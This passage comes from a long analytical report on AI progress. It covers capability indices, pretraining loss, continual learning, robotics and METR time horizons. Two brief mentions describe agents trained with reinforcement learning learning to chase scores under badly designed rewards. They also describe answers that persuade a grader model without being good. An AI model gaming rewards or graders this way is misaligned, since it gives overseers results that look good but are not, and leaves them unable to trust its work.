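where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer estimates all of these from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Models can then share a scale even if they took different tests.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The fitted date is a few months before o1's release, but a break in a noisy trend is hard to date exactly. Growth in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models complete, sped up by about 40% from October 2024.

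Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so the analysis cannot establish a precise rate or how long it will last. Developers also adopted heavier reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more inference compute within a few months of each other, which makes the effects of these changes hard to separate.

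The statistical model behind the index determines how far apart the scores are, so scores can rise twice as fast without intelligence, in any deeper sense, growing twice as fast. Still, the acceleration also appears in time horizons, which METR measures quite differently.

The recent faster growth in AI time horizons might have been a one-off. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers had been spending far less compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, so they could increase it very quickly until it caught up. A company can make the hundredfold increase from 1% of its pretraining budget to 100% only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total budget. On this view, the increase brings the older, slower trend forward by less than a year.

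The index has not yet shown such a slowdown. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the top score rose by about 1.5 points a month. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, a score of 158.6, a rise of about 1.2 points a month since GPT-5. The difference between the two rates is within the uncertainty of the scores.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining seemed to stall while the index accelerated. At the end of 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which companies released surprisingly good small models but no dramatically better large ones. Press reports said that several large training runs had disappointed the companies. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the stall, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really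 big AI models gone?* argued that the stall was temporary and attributed it to a shortage of chips and to new ways of getting more performance from the same compute.

OpenAI's November 2026 post supports the idea of a pause. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model reached about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that it began to solve open problems in mathematics. The post also uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, as if the model were choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens at each step.

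METR analysed the figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve.

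The loss fell less steadily than a single factor of seven suggests. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then hardly moved for almost three years. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, it fell by an average of a little over 0.04 a year, about twice the rate before the break and well under a third of the rate since. This fits an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

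OpenAI's own account is compatible with this. In it, the company credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. It does not say how much came from research and how much from compute.

The measurements have problems too. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so some of the flat period could come from this change. The test set is also small. However, Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for one of its own models on the same data with the same tokens, so low losses on this test are not unique to OpenAI.

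Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how far they develop AI before they can monitor it well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is that it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. The figures he gives, which a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reproduces, include these for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

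| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

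Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the measure once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. He published Anthropic's loss curve, but Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of different companies' curves, not their heights, because the companies measure loss on different data. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about policy and very little about how their models improved.

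Loss and capability also diverged in the other direction in 2026, when the loss broke its trend but the Epoch index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a hard benchmark problem may take thousands, so a model that gets better at predicting single tokens may not improve equally on such problems. Alternatively, reinforcement learning on the new, stronger base models may have only begun, in which case some of the benefit is still to come.

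### Size or method

The record supports the research reading: reinforcement learning and inference drove progress while pretraining stalled, and in 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again.

The gain from GPT-4o to o3 counts against the claim that size alone is enough, because it came with practically no change in pretraining loss. It did take more compute, for reinforcement learning and for longer answers, but developers first had to find a way to use that compute effectively.

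Method also matters within pretraining. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that between May 2024 and early 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 separate improvements. That is a 33-fold speedup with no extra hardware. Some of these improvements may not work for models thousands of times larger, so the speedup for frontier models could be much smaller.

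Training compute explains even less of the progress at Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ in 2025 if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of growth. Most of these Claude models therefore outperform older ones with less than a tenth of the compute that this pattern would have predicted a year earlier, though the largest may be exceptions. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR ruled out additional compute as the cause, although Anthropic redacted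 much of the evidence from the public version.

GPT-4.5 still benefited from its larger size, scoring ten points above GPT-4o with only modest reinforcement learning, as the scaling law would suggest. But it was expensive to train and run, and reinforcement learning offered more improvement for less money. By the 2022 formula, halving the remaining gap to the floor takes about a hundred times the compute, and halving it again multiplies that by more than another hundred, so a company that relied on size alone would soon run out of chips and money.

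The view that only engineering work remains is consistent with this evidence, since it already counts reinforcement learning and long chains of thought among today's methods. But its defenders have to explain why the list of methods is complete now when earlier lists were not.

### Tasks without checkable answers

The most important doubt for transformative AI is whether the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to work that a program cannot check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which consist largely of programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy and developers have concentrated their training. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions for which developers had not specifically trained them. The lack of acceleration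 is what we would expect if the gains were narrow, but the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to detect a change.

Even in programming, passing the tests is only part of the job. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All the changes passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Maintainers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the tests do not measure. Programming has unusually good tests, so the gap could be larger in law or management.

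There is reason to expect some transfer, since a model that learns to check its work, notice a contradiction and try another approach in mathematics can use those habits elsewhere. Developers can also create rewards for work that is harder to verify, for instance by having a second model grade each answer against criteria written by experts. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois discusses the move from verifiable rewards to messier measures of usefulness. But a grader model can be wrong, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding its mistakes, so an answer that persuades the grader is not always a good one. On difficult questions, human experts may also struggle to tell the difference.

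How much reinforcement learning is limited by its need for automatic scoring depends on the route to transformative AI. Replacing most office workers would take a great deal of judgment that nobody can score automatically. Parts of AI research are much easier to score, since a program can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss or runs faster. Reinforcement learning could therefore make models very good at improving AI while leaving them mediocre at much office work and at the parts of research that depend on choosing a worthwhile question.

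## Learning on the job and acting in the physical world

People get better at work even when nobody scores it automatically. A new employee learns how the office runs, which mistakes matter and which shortcuts are safe, and still remembers this a year later. AI models do not yet learn this way. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning: gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training, without losing earlier knowledge. Sceptics cite this and competent action in the physical world more often than any other gaps, so both are good tests of the premise that whatever models lack is either unnecessary for transformative AI or within reach of current methods.

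### Why the weights stay fixed

Companies normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, although some products save a user's corrections in a separate file. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that freezing protects the model. If every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget some of its original training. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* notes that freezing also saves money, because companies can serve many users at once from one shared set of weights. This is much harder if each user's copy has learned different things.

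A model with only two weights is enough to show the forgetting. Suppose its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) give the right answer. Task B is to answer 0 when the input is (1, 0). The same weights give 1, so the developer trains the model on task B. The standard algorithm changes each weight in proportion to its input. The second input in task B is 0, so only the first weight changes, and it falls until the answer is right. The weights are now (0, 1), and the model answers 1 on task A instead of 2.

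The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. Training did not find them because task B contains no information about w₂ and the developer had stopped training on task A. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

Going back to the old task solves the problem here. Correcting task A from (0, 1) gives (0.5, 1.5), and correcting task B then gives (0, 1.5). Each further round halves the remaining error on A, so the weights approach (0, 2). Developers do the same with real models by mixing old training material with the new. But they have to keep the old material and train on it again, which is expensive when it runs to trillions of tokens. A network with billions of weights almost certainly has settings that would suit both the old skills and the new ones, but they are hard to find from the new material alone.

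### Notes instead of new weights

The main alternative is to change what the model reads instead of its weights. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. If the window is long enough, an agent can read all of a project's files before it starts. It can also write notes for later sessions, such as a list of a client's preferences. With retrieval, software searches a larger store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

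In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei replied that a model could do the job after studying the earlier interviews and edits and questioning the staff. He said that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, and that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a memory, while few other jobs leave such a complete written record.

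An agent that keeps notes in its context window will eventually run out of space, though not always soon. An agent with a million-token window might keep half of it free for the current task. If it added 10,000 tokens of lasting notes a day, the other half would fill up in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, that would take 500 days, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model with one that had a longer window.

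What notes can hold matters more. In the two-weight example, the developer could have kept the weights (1, 1) and added a note that the answer for (1, 0) is 0, and both tasks would then work. But given a new input, (2, 0), the model with the note would answer 2, because the note covers only (1, 0). The weights (0, 2) contain a general rule and would give 0. Language models generalise from notes much better than this. Still, *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that learning from context probably recombines abilities a model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. If so, notes should work well for teaching a model a client's preferences, but less well for teaching it a craft.

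### What the 2026 experiments found

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of continual learning. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained twenty of them, one at a time, into Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Then they asked the model about the first nineteen. Some questions required only recall, and others required the model to use the fact, such as by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside.

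When the team trained each fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% when the team used 24 varied examples for each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. In a follow-up experiment, the team traced the difference to the later training. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the training method separately for the first fact and the later ones. The method for the first fact had no clear effect on how well the model retained it. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first from about 8% to about 46%.

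The model kept some trace of the facts it had forgotten. At the end of the runs with repeated statements, it got every question about 54 facts wrong, yet it still gave the original sentences a much higher probability than it had before learning them. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the team had taught later. New training may therefore lead the model to answer with the wrong fact without erasing the right one, although the team did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

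Putting a fact in the prompt worked much better than training it into the weights. After training on all twenty facts with varied examples, the model correctly answered about 46% of the questions that required it to use an earlier fact, compared with 77% when the fact was put back in the prompt. The training also cut accuracy on a small set of unrelated mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%. An earlier version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), tested how well facts lasted through training on as many as 100 later ones and concluded that context was the reliable place for any fact that had to last. The revised abstract omits that conclusion. More caution is reasonable, because the models were small and most of the facts contradicted their earlier training, which makes such facts harder to learn than ordinary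 news.

Learning a fact is only one kind of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods under four kinds of change, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One method, self-distillation, trains a model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version.

| What changed | The test | What helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
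| The subject | Tool use, then financial questions, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting level on all three | A method that rewrites the prompt raised the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia, November 2025 to February 2026 | Reinforcement learning gained 1.6 points on average without trading old facts for new ones | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed, from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
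| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years | Reinforcement learning lost accuracy, since the reward was often a matter of luck |
| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of linked steps in an email program | Written notes raised success on three-step chains from 32% to 47% | Success was close to zero on ten-step chains |

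Self-distillation was the best method in the first test and among the worst in the second. Keeping a model close to its earlier version protects old skills, but it provides no way to identify which old information is out of date. No method did well under all four kinds of change. Continual learning may be several problems with different solutions, so a single breakthrough may not solve it.

Notes have weaknesses too. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models improve with experience on realistic tasks, using a measure that excludes what the models could already do. Agents often relied too heavily on their latest observation or failed to reuse something they had learned earlier. Leaving past experience in the context worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. ImprintBench, the benchmark in *Measuring the Limits of Continual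 Learning for LLMs*, uses news events, changes to open-source software and people's changing preferences. A system has to drop outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old knowledge, recall facts that are only indirectly relevant, and recognise what it doesn't know. Retrieval-based and training-based systems both failed in systematic ways, so better storage alone will not be enough.

The most promising results come from new designs. In Titans, researchers at Google added a small memory network that changes its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen. Their later design, Hope, has layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can absorb new material while slow ones preserve the old. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains a further step, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research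 described on 27 October 2026. The model periodically stops taking input and enters a "sleep" phase, in which it moves recent knowledge into unused parameters and then practises on examples it generates by mixing knowledge from different fields. When the researchers taught it one unfamiliar language after another, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, while models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning forgot more.

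These tests were small by frontier standards. The mathematics test of the sleep method used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest Titans model had 760 million. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just makes a model forget a little less. He thinks a real continual learner would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was solving, whereas people still prepare the data for all of these designs.

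Some models can now edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model changed some of its own weights and raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from a small edit suggests that the small model already had most of the necessary knowledge. The difficult part of continual learning is accumulating improvements, which the 27-billion-parameter model did not do because it started each session from its original weights.

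### Predictions that 2026 would settle it

Anthropic's staff have been the most optimistic. Amodei said in 2025 that continual learning was probably less difficult than it seemed. That December his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to *Perspectives on continual learning*, a collection of forecasts and survey answers.

With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas looks likely to be wrong if he meant a widely used model that keeps learning by updating its weights. In October, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* explained that deployed models still did not update their underlying knowledge from new experience. Google's sleep method is research rather than a product. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of a solution within one or two years, so his forecast can't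 be proved wrong before 2028.

Douglas looks closer to right under a looser definition of "solved". In February the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that stored skills and context would prove good enough, and that this would be clear within the year. The policy writer Dean Ball reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while planning a new project, brought up a data problem from an unrelated project two months earlier, which it had found by looking through the old files. A human engineer who did this would get credit for learning from experience. But the June results from Asawa and colleagues, and the failures on ImprintBench, make it hard to call learning on the job solved for work in general.

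Hassabis still counted continual learning among the unsolved problems in April 2026, yet his AGI forecasts have shortened. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that earlier in the year he expected AGI in three to five years, and by October in two to three. These views are consistent if he expects researchers to solve the problem soon, as we would expect on the research reading. According to Tom's Guide, he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AGI seriously, so the exact dates should be treated with some caution.

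### Why robots are behind

A robot has to learn in places its developers never saw. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that robots which do well in controlled settings still fail at most household tasks. Better motors and hands would help, but they may not be the main problem. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), also by Patel, points out that people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, and can then do useful work with them. For any task that a remote operator can manage, the machine is already good enough and only the controller is missing. (The argument says nothing about tasks that need a finer touch than today's robot hands have.)

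The usual training methods do not transfer easily. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be both checked and repeated exactly. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a broken program and compare their repairs, but cannot give a thousand robots the same kitchen with the same dirty plates, let alone reset it after each attempt. Developers can build simulated kitchens, but this takes a lot of work, and a robot that has learned to grip simulated plates may drop real ones. People need neither identical kitchens nor simulators because they learn a lot from a few attempts, and a model that did the same would not need them either.

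Robots also forget, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same conflict between learning new tasks and remembering old ones that appears in language models. On LIBERO, a benchmark in which robots learn a sequence of tasks, ordinary training on one task after another can prepare a robot better for new tasks than methods designed for lifelong learning, but the robot remembers less of the old ones. Adding a separate module for each new skill prevents interference, but the modules take up storage and the right one must be chosen each time.

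Some of the newest work lets a robot's model adapt on the spot. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports a method from November for updating a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. When a prediction is wrong, perhaps because the light has changed or an object weighs less than expected, the model adjusts during planning. This is a modest form of continual learning, aimed at the robot's immediate surroundings, which a robot would need when entering an unfamiliar room.

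Driverless cars are a partial exception. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Machines can therefore act safely in at least one busy, unpredictable physical setting. But roads have unusually clear rules, the cars rarely need to touch anything, and the technology took well over a decade to develop.

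Driverless cars, the exception, still mishandle some situations. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It says nobody was hurt. Almost any human driver would know to stop for police cars blocking the road, even without having seen that exact arrangement before. Waymo can correct the mistake in every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but its engineers have to make the correction.

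### LeCun's case against learning from text

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks and a co-author of the November world-model research, has long argued that a system trained to predict text cannot come to understand the physical world. Part of his argument is about quantity. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which gives

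16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. At roughly 4 bytes each, that is about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or half as much. People therefore learn about gravity, solidity and cause and effect from a source that text models never use.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Each moment of vision is almost identical to the next, while text contains what somebody thought was worth writing down. People who are blind from birth also understand the physical world very well without any of the visual data in the calculation. Leading models now train on images and video as well as text, so the strict version of LeCun's argument applies only to training on text alone, which companies are moving away from.

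LeCun's forecasts have a mixed record. In a 2022 interview he said that even a hypothetical GPT-5000 would never learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could easily answer questions about such situations. But predicting in words that a cup will move doesn't show that a system can carry a tray of cups across a crowded room. LeCun's argument is now much weaker for reasoning about the physical world, but it still has considerable force for acting in it.

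He has also argued that errors in generated text build up. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, the chance of a 5,000-token answer containing no errors is less than 1%. The formula is right, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back, and agents can run a test and read the result, so long answers fail far less often than the formula predicts.

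As a remedy, LeCun proposes a world model that predicts the important features of what comes next, instead of every word or pixel. For example, a robot needs to know that a falling glass will probably break, but not where each splinter will land. This design is sensible for planning, and researchers are making it more adaptable with the NYU method. But no system built this way has yet matched language models across a wide range of intellectual work, so the argument that transformative AI requires it depends mainly on the problems of robots.

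### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a different criticism, that a language model learns what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what happens when it acts. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the "big world hypothesis" behind this criticism: the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so everything an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting as long as it acts. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

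The hypothesis is very plausible, but it doesn't determine how often the agent needs corrections or where it has to store them. Companies already release improved models every few months, and a model can read news the day it comes out. Amodei also disputes the comparison with human learning. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, since a model starts as a blank slate and a baby doesn't. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, reports that Amodei finds Sutton's puzzle interesting but thinks it probably doesn't matter.

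Reinforcement learning has weakened Sutton's complaint as well. A model that tries thousands of ways to repair a program and learns from the test results is learning from the consequences of its actions. But this learning takes place in environments its developers built, and it ends when they release the model. Sutton would want it to continue in the real world, where nobody has prepared the tasks.

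He says forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used units of a network so that they can learn something new. The published evidence is about a related but separate problem, in which networks lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on 2,000 image tasks in a row, and accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the end. Continual backpropagation preserved the networks' ability to learn. Keeping that ability does not by itself stop a network from overwriting old skills, and nobody has shown that these ideas cure forgetting in a frontier language model.

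His other claim, that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake", fits poorly with Google's sleep method, in which practice on self-generated examples is one of the two main stages. Researchers have rarely tested the kind of agent Sutton describes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that many benchmarks in his field use sequences of tasks fixed in advance. A benchmark from the broader field of continual learning consists of internet photographs from 2004 to 2014, arranged by date. A system can learn from these photographs how everyday objects changed in appearance, but it never acts, so it never learns what its actions do.

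### Whether transformative AI needs either ability

Whether transformative AI requires robots depends on which of Karnofsky's descriptions a system has to meet. Doing most of the world's full-time jobs would almost certainly require them, because so many people work in farming, construction, transport, cleaning and care. The alternative threshold, doing jobs that earn more than half of world wages, is easier to reach without robots because office work is relatively well paid. But a system without robots would probably still have to do nearly all well-paid cognitive work, including many jobs that take people months to learn.

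Patel thinks notes would not be enough for those jobs. He argues that new employees are often of little use for their first few months, and that an AI that stays at that stage will not change the world much. Amodei thinks broad training plus learning from context may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and is already enough to earn trillions of dollars. Both could be right about the next few years, because revenue on that scale would fall short of an industrial revolution.

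The few specialists who have answered the question directly disagree about how much continual learning matters. In the survey in *Perspectives on continual learning*, which uses the jobs definition, four of six AI safety researchers thought it more than 50% likely that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners. Five of seven thought it less than 50% likely that continual learners would be widespread within three years. The survey has too few answers to show much beyond this disagreement.

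An AI scientist could more easily do without both abilities. Mathematics, software and much of theoretical physics require no physical work, and a research project usually leaves a written record that the next agent can read. Laboratory science does require physical work, but people or simple automated equipment could carry out experiments that an AI had designed. Such an AI would fall slightly short of Karnofsky's longer definition, which requires it to do everything human scientists do without their help, but it could still speed up technological progress enough to meet the shorter one.

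Continual learning therefore probably matters more than robotics to the claim that the technologies are in place. People can do physical tasks for an AI, and a remote operator needs little training to do so. It is much harder to give an AI experience that nobody has written down, such as knowing why a negotiation went badly or which of a hundred failed experiments deserves another attempt.

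## How well AI does long, loosely defined work, including AI research

Deciding which failed experiment to retry is hard partly because nobody can tell for months whether the decision was right. Mathematics doesn't have this delay, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line. Its questions are also precise, and most of the relevant knowledge is in print. If AI can do any hard intellectual work on its own, it should be able to do mathematics.

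In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how often prime numbers occur. A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition in a list. Each condition names three of the variables or their opposites and requires at least one of the three to be true. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The refutation is a method that solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

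Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

These results are evidence against some sceptics' view that people have to make all the conceptual leaps. But people had already stated both problems and recognised their importance, and anyone could tell when the AI had finished. Most research starts with a vaguer question, and researchers often disagree about whether they have answered it.

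### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how AI copes with longer work. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes an average of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

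chance of success = σ(k × ln(h ÷ t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance is one half.

When an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would. Its even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

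When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year and reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months.

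The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The human times for long tasks were especially weak in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them, and METR estimated the rest.

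Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time humans take, so the recent doublings of the horizon are probably comparable with one another.

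The tasks leave out much of what ordinary work involves, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in such work. Every task in the original set had to have a result that a program could score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from this and other features that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR itself had listed these differences from ordinary work. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test.

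METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first failure is more telling because designing useful evaluations is a normal part of AI research. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so their judgment is behind but improving.

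### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at work that its researchers need done. In September, it announced in the first of two reports called *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

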